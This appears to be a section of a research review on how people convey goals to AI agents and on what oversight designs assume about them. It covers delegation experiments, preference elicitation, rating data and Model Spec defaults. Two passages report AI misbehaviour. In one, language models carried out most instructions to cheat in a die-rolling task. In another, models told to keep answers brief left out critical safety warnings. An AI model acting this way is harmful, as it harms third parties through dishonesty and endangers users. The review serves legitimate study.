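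People and the AI may also have struggled with the same images. If people whose uncertain images went to the AI automatically were also right on 87% of the images they kept, their overall score of 77.5% implies that the AI was right on only 59% of the images it received, far below its usual 77%. This calculation may underestimate the AI's accuracy, because the researchers suspect that some people in this group claimed to be certain to avoid losing an image. But it shows that recognizing what one is bad at helps only if the other option is better at it.

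Feedback didn't help either. In a third experiment, with 289 people, some saw the correct answer after each image, next to their own answer and the AI's. They handed over 12.4% of the images and were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for people without feedback. In both groups, half the people handed over at most one image in 100. The average participant could have gained more than 20 points by handing over every image, and could have seen this without judging any image individually.

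The researchers found little sign that people disliked using the AI, since people in the second experiment readily followed the advice to delegate more. Participants in the third experiment may have overrated themselves or preferred to do the task they had signed up for. Their accuracy was also unusually low, which the researchers link to a general decline in work on the recruitment platform during the pandemic, so some may have paid little attention to the feedback.

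A principal who picks a channel has a harder problem than these participants did. The consultant, for example, needs to know how well they write emails and how well they answer questions, but rarely has a correct answer to compare with the result.

### Methods that feel effective

Experience doesn't always correct a bad choice of method, possibly because people can misjudge which method worked better even after trying both. In 2008, the psychologists Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork had people learn the styles of 12 painters. They showed some painters' works one painter at a time and mixed the other painters' works together. People were later better at identifying who had made a new painting if that painter's works had been mixed with others. Yet most of them said afterwards that seeing one painter at a time had helped them at least as much.

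Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found in 2019 that students in Harvard physics classes scored higher on a test after working through problems together than after listening to a polished lecture on the same material, but felt they had learned more from the lecture. In both studies, people seem to have judged a method by how smoothly it went. Studying mixed paintings and solving problems in a group make people struggle, which can feel like failing to learn.

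A principal could make the same mistake. Writing a quick email feels smooth, while answering ten questions about the trip feels slow, even if the consultant remembers the birthday only at the seventh question. The analogy also suggests that trying both methods may not be enough to show people which one serves them better, because they can misread their experience of each.

But more effort doesn't always produce a better statement of a goal. The people who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster ended up less satisfied with it. The learning studies also had a test that measured what everyone was trying to achieve, and no such test exists for what the consultant wants from a trip. The studies therefore give principals good reason to distrust the feeling that a channel is working, but no reason to assume that the more tiring channel is better.

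### Interactive questions and written prompts

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared channels using people's own preferences. They gave 388 people five minutes to convey what they wanted to the language model GPT-4 in one of three areas:

- which online articles they would like to read;
- when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread;
- which email addresses a piece of software should accept as valid.

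Some people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others answered the model's open-ended questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged borderline cases it made up. For the articles, further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and the model predicted their answers from what each person had told it. If the model gave a 0.8 chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't.

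People often gave more useful information by answering the model's questions than by providing their own prompts or labels. They also reported that answering questions took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. As with a master list of objectives, some of these considerations may have been new preferences rather than forgotten ones.

Effort matters because the most accurate channel isn't always the best one to use. Li and colleagues define a good way of eliciting a specification $s$ as one that keeps this total low:

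$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(s)$$

Here $C$ is the time and effort the specification takes, $A$ is how far the model's decisions differ from the person's own, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on each. Suppose an email takes the consultant 2 minutes and leads to a good trip 60% of the time, while answering questions takes 10 minutes and leads to a good trip 75% of the time. If the consultant would spend 100 minutes to avoid a bad trip, the total is 2 + 0.40 × 100 = 42 minutes for the email and 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 35 for the questions, so the questions are better. If the consultant would spend only 40 minutes to avoid a bad trip, the totals are 18 and 20, and the email is better. Someone who picks the less accurate channel may therefore be making a well-informed choice.

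In this experiment, the questions were often more accurate than a written prompt and also seemed easier, so people have little reason to prefer writing a prompt to save effort. But each person used only one method, and nobody predicted which would work best. The experiment shows that a principal who writes a prompt out of habit may be missing a better option, but it doesn't show that people would choose the prompt if offered both.

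The size of the advantage may also have changed. Current models can ask much better questions than GPT-4 could in 2023, but they can also infer more from a short prompt, and it isn't obvious which improvement matters more.

### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Agents can also learn from feedback on behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that scored a whole type of situation, and comparisons between two such descriptions.

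Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which many developers use because they assume that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. Descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions, generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added random errors, performance tended to drop more with ratings and comparisons than with descriptions.

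The experiment had no human participants. A program produced all the feedback from a known reward function or from agents already trained on it, so the experiment measured how much an agent could learn from each kind of feedback, not how well a person would give it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice. A person might easily say which of two walks looks better but have no idea what score to give "leaning forward with the left leg raised".

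Still, the results suggest that principals can't rely on a general rule about which channel is best, because the ranking depended on the environment. Checking how well the agent has understood them isn't enough either. Some agents behaved well after learning a reward very different from the true one, and others behaved badly after learning one close to it. A principal could therefore correctly judge which channel conveyed their goal more accurately and still pick the one that led to worse behaviour.

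### Channels that change what people ask for

The method people use may also influence their goal. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people watch ten private die rolls. People earned the value of each roll they reported in cents, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

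| Method | What the person did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the machine on honest reports, partly dishonest reports, or reports that were always six | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

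In a second experiment, 801 people could also choose to report the rolls themselves. The figures for those who used the machine were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people want the extra money but don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" can't avoid noticing that this is a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state what the machine will do. The results were much the same when the researchers relabelled the dial to ask only how much the machine should prioritize profit. This is some evidence against another possible explanation for part of the difference, that people could choose one of the dial's five intermediate settings as a reasonable compromise without thinking of it as a request to lie.

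It is hard to say which method served these people best. If what they did without a machine showed their real goal, almost all of them wanted to be honest, and the dial led most people to ask for something else. But a person who wanted both more money and a clear conscience could get them from the dial. The experiment doesn't settle whether the dial revealed a suppressed wish or created a new one. Either way, a principal who asks only which method conveys their goal most accurately assumes that the goal would be the same with each.

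The method had no clear effect on whether people used the machine. About half did with each method, although the researchers had predicted that more would when the method let them cheat without saying so. The method did greatly affect what people requested. Each person could choose only between one method and doing the task themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have picked the dial over the rules.

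In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. With the same die-rolling task, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, much as with the rules. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, depending on the task, while the language models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, carried out about 60% to 95%. A person who expects an assistant to quietly ignore a bad instruction could therefore be badly wrong about how a language model will respond to it. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

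### How rarely researchers have tested the choice itself

To test whether people pick the method that serves them best, an experiment would need to record what they expect from each method, which one they choose, and how well each one works for a goal of their own. Most of the experiments recorded only some of these.

| | Recorded expectations | Offered a choice of method | Compared how well methods worked | Used people's own goals |
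|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fügener and colleagues | Only about people's own answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kornell and Bjork | Only afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Köbis and colleagues | No | Only whether to delegate | No agreed standard | Yes |

Two of the studies of people specifying tasks for machines come close to testing this, because they recorded both what people liked and how well they did. People checking formal rules tended to prefer plain English but did no better with it. People choosing between reward functions mostly disliked working without a score, and they also did worse without one. In both studies, people judged specifications that someone else had written.

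The evidence that people misjudge channels for conveying goals is mostly indirect. The strongest evidence is the email experiment, in which people overrated the worse medium more than the better one. The delegation experiments show that people can also choose badly when they know how good the other option is and have money at stake. Neither result shows how often a principal picks the wrong channel, or how much worse off that leaves them.

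Direct tests may be lacking partly because they are hard to design. If the consultant first writes an email about the Lisbon trip and then answers questions about it, the email has already made them think about what they want, which gives the questions an unfair advantage. If different people use each channel, the researchers learn which one works better on average but not which one suits the consultant. A fairer test would give each person many similar tasks, such as planning 30 trips. The researchers would assign the channel at random for 20 of them, ask the person which channel had worked better, and let them choose for the remaining ten.

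## Stated priorities and actual ratings among users of language models

People often direct language models both by describing what they want in a settings page, which the model reads before every conversation, and by rating its replies. The two can conflict. If a consultant asks for factual answers in the settings but gives higher ratings to long ones, a model that follows the settings will behave differently from one trained on the ratings.

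### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on how well users' stated priorities match their ratings comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on sliders from 0 to 100. Most then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's first message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see.

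After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first reply on the same attributes, and rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated in the survey.

Seven attributes appeared both in the survey and after each conversation. Their average importance was 90 for being helpful and relevant, 89 for factual information, 87 for good writing, 81 for safety, 76 for covering several viewpoints, 70 for creativity and 54 for reflecting the person's own values. Since most people rated several attributes near the top of the scale, a person's relative priorities are more informative about that person than the raw scores.

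### What the ratings rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied a form of policy capturing to 29,347 of these replies, rated by 1,396 people. It compared only replies to the same message, so differences between people or questions can't explain the results. It also controlled for which model wrote each reply.

The researchers measured twelve features of the text. Seven stood for the attributes in the survey, and five were things the survey had never asked about. These are some of the results:

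| Feature of the reply | Attribute it stood for | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Few cut-off sentences or repetitions | Well written | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Safe | +0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factual | −0.51 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

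Reply length had the strongest association with ratings, although the sliders didn't include it as a priority. People also tended to prefer the longer of two replies from the same model, so the association isn't only due to better models writing more. But longer replies may also have contained more useful information, and the analysis can't separate length from other qualities that tend to accompany it.

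Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, and about 13% of the replies broke off mid-sentence, so it was reasonable to want more text. The result may not apply to current models, which can write much longer replies.

### Whether stated priorities predicted the ratings

If stated priorities describe what people reward, someone who puts factual information first should give it more weight than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person's priorities:

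$$w_{ik} = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the number of points person $i$ adds for one standard deviation of feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the weight for someone who gives the attribute average priority. $S_{ik}$ is how far the person rated the attribute above their own average, in standard deviations. If stated priorities predict the weights, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

For helpfulness, $\beta$ was about 3.7 and $\gamma$ was 0.69. Someone who rated helpfulness one standard deviation above their own average would add about 4.4 points for a more relevant reply, instead of 3.7. This was the largest of the seven effects, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven attributes. It remained significant after the correction when they used absolute importance instead of relative priorities. The average $\gamma$ was 0.09, with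 a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so it could easily be zero.

The researchers then replaced the text measures with other people's opinions. They used half of the participants to estimate how well each model's replies seemed to do on each attribute, and tested whether the other half's priorities predicted their ratings of those models. The average $\gamma$ was now 0.93, clearly above zero. For example, people who put safety first gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people considered safe.

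Models that seemed good in one respect usually seemed good in the others, so this result could have reflected general quality. But the average $\gamma$ was still 0.29 when the researchers adjusted for each model's general quality, and it fell to about zero when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. The sliders therefore contained some information about what people wanted.

### Four explanations for the mismatch

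Suppose the consultant puts factual information first and asks a model which part of Lisbon is quiet enough to sleep in before a talk. One reply uses 25 words to list four hotels with their prices. Another uses 60 words to explain which streets stay noisy at night. The text measure scores the first as more factual, because it counts numbers and capitalized words, but the consultant gives the second a higher rating. This could happen for several reasons:

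- *Poor self-insight.* The consultant believes that facts matter most but really rewards length.
- *A mismatched measure.* The consultant did reward facts, but the count of numbers and capital letters missed them.
- *Noise.* The consultant moved the slider carelessly, or would prefer the first reply tomorrow.
- *Weights that vary with the request.* The consultant wants bare facts about fares but an explanation when choosing where to stay.

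There is good evidence that the measures were mismatched. The count of numbers and capital letters was almost unrelated to whether people found a reply factual, whereas longer replies did seem more factual to them. Stated priorities also predicted ratings much better when the researchers used people's perceptions instead of counts. Part of that improvement may have occurred because an average of many opinions contains less noise than a count from a single reply. An intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features to predict people's perceptions, gave an average $\gamma$ of 0.33, which was not clearly different from either of the others.

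The same results count against the strongest version of poor self-insight, in which stated priorities reveal nothing about what people reward. A weaker version is still possible, in which people report a real impression without knowing what produced it. The consultant, for example, may sincerely find the second reply more factual because it is longer. The reasons people gave for their choices fit this weaker version. They closely followed how well people thought a reply had done on the named attribute but had very little relation to the reply's measured features, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. However, people gave their reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so they may have partly repeated themselves. Length was also not among the reasons they could rate.

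With only six conversations per person, the data were too noisy to show whether individuals have consistent weights. When Chen and colleagues fitted a person's weights separately to two random halves of their conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. Correlations were no higher than 0.044 even in simulations of people who did have stable weights.

In an analysis of everyone together, people differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, other things being equal.

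Noise in the ratings doesn't explain why stated priorities didn't predict the weights on text measures, because that estimate pooled more than 1,300 people. Noise in the sliders could have weakened the relation, but the same sliders predicted ratings of models that others perceived as strong.

The weights also varied with the request. Length added 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, while relevance added 1.4 points less. A person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as the average weight varied between people. People can't express this variation between requests on a slider that measures how important something is in general.

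### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also leave written comments on each conversation. Chen and colleagues used a program to find requests about length in these comments, and it detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. Participants typically added 5.6 points to a rating for an additional standard deviation of length. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would add about 3 points less. This relation between requests and ratings held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities on the seven sliders added no detectable information about how much weight they gave length.

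The program missed about four-fifths of the requests that a human reader would have found, and it was wrong about roughly a quarter of those it flagged. The requests had no detectable relation to the ratings in the conversation they were about. This may be because people who have just chosen a long reply have the most reason to complain about its length.

These results suggest that a general priority is a poor substitute for a specific request. An assistant told to "be helpful" can't know whether the consultant wants 50 words or 500. The results don't show that concrete statements are more accurate than abstract ones, because the requests were about length, which the sliders didn't cover, and people wrote them after seeing some replies. A slider for length, shown before the first conversation, might have worked just as well.

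### How much personal information improves predictions

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two replies a person would rate higher. A pooled model, which used the same weights for everyone, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
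| Weights fitted to the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with models' perceived strengths | +0.02 |
| Requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| A better statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the better pooled model. That gain is also uncertain, because the researchers tried a dozen sources of information and only this one had a 95% interval entirely above zero.

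People differed consistently in what they wanted, but their histories were too short to show how. Weights fitted to a person's own ratings did no better than the sliders, so these figures don't show that developers should infer people's priorities from their ratings instead of asking them.

An experiment with real users also found only a small benefit from adapting a model to each person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and had them compare four models without knowing which was which.

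| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best | Average length of first reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and adapted to the person | 31.8% | 355 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | 355 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 306 |
| Generic model with a written profile of the person | 17.7% | 262 |

After full conversations, people rated the adapted model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's ratings. The models with a written profile did worst, largely because their replies were shorter. Some of the profiles contained only demographic details, so this result does not test stated preferences alone. Models with those profiles averaged 52 points, while models whose profiles also summarized the person's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59, roughly the same as the generic model. All of these models were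 small or dated by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of a profile.

People's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. When participants rated and ranked the four models after the same conversations, their ratings and rankings put the same model first only 68.8% of the time.

Another study seems at first to show a much larger gap between readers' stated tastes and their choices. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value, then had each choose between 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with about 76% accuracy, while a language model given only the survey answers was right 61% of the time.

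This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers tested the model on the same ten pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best score. Guessing at random on all ten pairs, ten separate times, and keeping the best score would give about 74% on average. The inflation here should be smaller because successive versions of one model are similar. But a simpler method, whose score wasn't the best of several, reached only 62% using the same choices, barely more than the survey answers gave.

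Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered to readers, that 60 people may be too few, or that some stated tastes may be misleading. Preferences about fiction may also be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that words can capture at least 85% of a group's shared preferences in fields such as law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing, humour and academic peer review.

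### What users think of their own statements

PRISM's participants used sliders to record what they considered important, but they did not report how accurate they thought their settings were. Someone who set the sliders in a few seconds may have regarded them as a rough guess. A gap between priorities and ratings is therefore evidence about self-insight, but conclusions about calibration or resolution have to be inferred.

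*PRISM-X* comes closer to asking people how well they stated their preferences. In 2023, participants had written a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements and asked whether they still reflected their preferences. 92% agreed, though 47% then edited the text, usually slightly. This suggests that people's stated wishes are fairly stable and that people are satisfied with how they expressed them. They may be wrong to be satisfied, because people can endorse a statement that is a poor guide to their ratings. The choice blindness experiments are another reason for caution, since many participants accepted altered versions of their own opinions.

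Participants also found it more acceptable for a model to learn from their stated preferences or ratings than from inferences about them (74 versus 52 out of 100). Users may therefore favour stating their preferences because it gives them control, whether or not it is the most accurate way for a model to learn them.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) claim to have measured metacognition directly in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, a study of AI help with email. Each of 50 people made 15 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have AI draft. They mostly chose the email that would take more effort to write, and urgency had no overall effect. But when they ranked what mattered to them, urgency came first on average.

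Lai and colleagues call this poor "metacognitive accuracy", but they measured self-insight, because participants didn't say how sure they were of their rankings. The error was also smaller than it sounds, because participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on people's choices. The comparison favors the choice-based weights, because they seem to come from the same choices they were used to predict.

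People's explanations also changed. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave when choosing, but in 66% of their later reflections. Nisbett and Wilson's theory could explain this, because urgency is a plausible reason to want help. But the reflections covered almost three times as many themes as the earlier reasons, which could account for most of the increase.

Even someone who describes a preference correctly can misjudge how saving it will change an assistant's answers. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models 100 everyday questions, with and without a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Without the note, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical to the decision, depending on the model. With it, 12% to 64% did, and most of those gave no sign that anything was missing.

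In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to run a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Even a short answer can include such a warning, and one model with the note told the user to keep the generator at a distance in a 23-word answer. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show how they would have judged these answers. But a person who saved the note because they were tired of long emails could be right about the emails and still not realize that the note had also led the model to leave out a warning about the generator.

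## What oversight schemes assume about principals and how the evidence bears on them

An oversight scheme lets people direct an AI system, check its work, and correct or stop it. All oversight schemes depend on people to convey their goals, and many let them choose how. If the consultant can email an agent, compare itineraries, correct a draft booking or cancel it, the designer has to decide how much the agent should infer from the consultant's choice among these options. Jeon and colleagues gave a formula for the case where the designer trusts that choice most, which lets us work out what happens when people choose badly.

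### The meta-choice model

In their basic model, everything a principal does is a choice within a single channel. This works well if researchers decide which channel the person will use, for example by asking for demonstrations first and corrections later. But when several channels are available at once, someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it. In the meta-choice model, the robot treats that decision as evidence too. If the person's real goal is the reward $r$, the probability that they choose channel $i$ is

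$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_0 \cdot V_i(r)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_0 \cdot V_j(r)\big)}$$

- $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the channel, or more exactly the set of things the person could do through it, such as every correction they could make.
- $V_i(r)$ is the reward the person can expect from that channel, averaged over what they might do through it and how the robot would behave as a result.
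- $\beta_0$ is how reliably the person picks the best channel. At 0 they pick at random, and the higher it is, the more often they pick the best one.
- The sum covers all the available channels, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This assumes a lot of self-knowledge. The average in $V_i(r)$ includes the mistakes the person will make in using the channel, such as pushing a heavy robot arm too far, so someone with a high $\beta_0$ must know how clumsy they are with each channel and how the robot will interpret their feedback.

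Jeon and colleagues tested the meta-choice model on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to a goal without entering lava. A simulated person could correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching off was best. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became surer that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In another layout, a correction was best, and the person's choice not to switch the robot off showed how much they wanted it to reach the goal. Robots that used the model had lower regret, meaning they lost less reward in new layouts from having learned the goal imperfectly, especially when $\beta_0$ was high.

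The simulated people chose their channels according to the formula. The experiment therefore shows how much a robot could learn if people chose this way, but not whether they do.

### What happens when people choose badly

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the consultant mainly wants to save money (goal 1) or arrive rested (goal 2), and considers them equally likely. Written rules suit the first goal, since a price limit is easy to write down, and comparisons suit the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected value of the trip is:

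| | Written rules | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1: save money | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Goal 2: arrive rested | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With $\beta_0 = 10$, the consultant would choose rules with probability $e^7/(e^7+e^5)$, or about 0.88, under goal 1 and 0.12 under goal 2. An agent that sees the consultant choose rules should therefore put

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

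on goal 1, before reading a word of them. But if the consultant would have chosen rules equally often under either goal, the choice reveals nothing and the right answer is still 0.5.

Other kinds of misjudgement have different effects:

| How the consultant chooses | Chance of choosing rules under goal 1 | Chance of choosing rules under goal 2 | Correct probability of goal 1 after seeing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
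| As the model assumes | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Overrates both channels by 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Overrates only rules by 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Always writes rules | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a person overrates both channels equally, the errors cancel out, as before. Overrating only one channel does harm, and the people who emailed sarcastic statements made that kind of mistake. A person who always writes rules is also hard to tell from one who chooses channels well, because both look consistent. To tell them apart, the agent would have to see whether the person changes channels when their goal changes.

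The error can even outweigh what the consultant wrote. Suppose the rules ask for a hotel on a quiet street, a request three times as likely from someone who wants to arrive rested as from someone who wants to save money. From the text alone, the agent should put 25% on goal 1. If it also applies the meta-choice model, the consultant's use of rules raises that to 71%, and the agent concludes that the consultant probably cares more about money than sleep.

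Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the robot assumes the wrong $\beta_0$, which represents how well the person chooses channels, and averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen goals. When the simulated person was at least moderately good at choosing, getting the exact value wrong barely changed the robot's beliefs. When the person chose channels at random, a robot that assumed otherwise had high regret. The researchers concluded that it is safer to drop that assumption if people turn out to be poor at choosing channels.

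That advice seems right, but their test covered only random choice, not a consistent bias towards one channel. People may also choose a channel because it is quick. Jeon and colleagues mention that the model could account for effort, but the agent would then need to know how much the person minds that effort. Otherwise, it could treat a busy consultant's choice to send a two-minute email as evidence about Lisbon.

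### Letting the principal choose freely

The simplest design offers every channel and lets principals use whichever they like. To benefit, they have to rank the channels correctly, though they needn't know how well each one works. If the agent also applies the meta-choice model, the principals' ranking has to change with their goal. A principal who picks a poor channel teaches the agent less than they could have, and if the agent is using the model, they may also teach it something false.

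Most of the evidence on ranking is discouraging. The email senders judged poorly, and so did people deciding which images to hand to an AI system and people judging which way of studying painters' styles had helped them more.

Experiments on teaching robots are a little more encouraging. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared guiding a robot's arm by hand, steering it with a joystick and directing it with hand gestures. Guiding the arm by hand was generally the easiest and most efficient method, so people who picked the easiest would have done well. However, the researchers tested whether the robot could repeat the recorded movement, which is much simpler than working out what someone wants.

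People also seem to prefer different channels for different purposes. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students preferred to control the robot by guiding its arm by hand, but preferred remote control for collecting data at scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes research in which people usually preferred to re-rank a robot's suggestions when it had many possible actions, and to make small improvements to its movements when the task was complex.

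This shows that people adapt their choice to the task, which somewhat supports letting them choose. But the meta-choice model also requires the choice to vary with the person's goal when the task stays the same. The consultant's choice of rules is evidence about their goal only if they would have booked the same trip another way if they had wanted something else from it.

Principals might choose better if they could see what the agent had understood. For example, a consultant who sees that the agent is about to look for Sunday flights has a good reason to add to the email or call. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner, either a virtual character or a robot using its gaze, indicate what it thought the correct next action was. They found that this could improve people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot could do.

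Letting people choose freely takes little work from the designer and leaves people in charge. They also suffer the consequences of a bad choice, often without knowing they made one.

### Setting a default

A designer can spare principals most of this by deciding which channel the agent should normally trust. OpenAI took this approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the version announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of that.

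The Model Spec gives each principle one of five levels of authority, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). No instruction in a conversation can override a "Root" principle, and only OpenAI can set "System" ones. Developers can change "Developer" principles, users can set aside "User" ones with an explicit instruction, and a "Guideline" no longer applies if the context makes clear that it doesn't fit. OpenAI wants as many principles as possible to be guidelines, to give users the most freedom.

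When instructions are the default, people need to compare channels only if the default suits them badly, but they still have to know what they want well enough to write it down. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. People described the weights behind their choices better than observers did, but students left more than half of their objectives off their lists. Even when instructions are the clearest signal available, they can omit much of what matters.

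OpenAI's Model Spec allows for some of this. Under it, models should look beyond the literal words to what the person is trying to achieve, and keep what users said separate from what the model has inferred. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because ordering the cake straight away would ignore the earlier request and refusing would take that request too far.

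In this example, the default of trusting instructions doesn't settle which request to follow, because both are instructions. The user knew themselves well when they predicted the impulse, but the agent can't tell whether the new request comes from that impulse or is for a special occasion.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases. A harder case would be one where a consultant has ruled out early flights and is now asleep, but booking a 7 a.m. departure before midnight would save €300. To ask, the agent would have to either wake the consultant or wait until morning and lose the saving.

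Users can change a default, but the evidence from retirement savings plans suggests that many won't. If people are as passive about channels, the designer's choice of default will matter much more than users' freedom to change it would suggest, and everyone whose task the default doesn't suit will have the same problem.

A default that suits most tasks is also hard to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites experiments in which language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. Other work in the survey suggests that telling an agent what to do is more efficient over short periods, while describing what is good or bad is more efficient over long ones. Designers have little to help them weigh such findings. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists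 on writing model specs.

Publishing a default lets users know what to expect. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), so users still have to check how a particular model treats their instructions.

### Having the system ask

An agent can also choose the channel itself, by estimating which one would tell it the most. If the consultant's two goals are equally likely and an answer points to the right one with probability $q$, the information in the answer, measured in bits, is

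$$I = 1 + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An answer provides one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is no better than a coin toss. Suppose the agent thinks that a comparison between a cheap itinerary and a restful one would reveal the right goal 90% of the time, and a written rule 75% of the time. The comparison would then provide 0.53 bits and the rule 0.19, so the agent asks for a comparison. But if the consultant is tired and picks the itinerary that fits their goal only 60% of the time, the comparison provides just 0.03 bits, and the agent should have asked for the rule. The agent, rather than the principal, now needs to know how reliable the principal is in each channel.

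Jeon and colleagues simulated this kind of selection on 25-by-25 grids. An agent that could request demonstrations or comparisons had lower regret than one that could request only demonstrations, and needed fewer requests than one that could request only comparisons. The simulated people always answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

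Having the agent choose the channel also removes the problems with the meta-choice model, because the agent has no reason to treat a channel the principal didn't pick as evidence about the goal.

Answering questions also requires less self-knowledge than writing a complete brief. Surgeons described more of an operation when interviewers prompted them, and people often conveyed more by answering a language model's questions than by writing a prompt.

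This depends on the agent asking at the right time, and agents rarely asked when a brief left out constraints. A designer could make agents ask a fixed set of questions before every important task, as a doctor does, but people would spend time on many questions that didn't matter.

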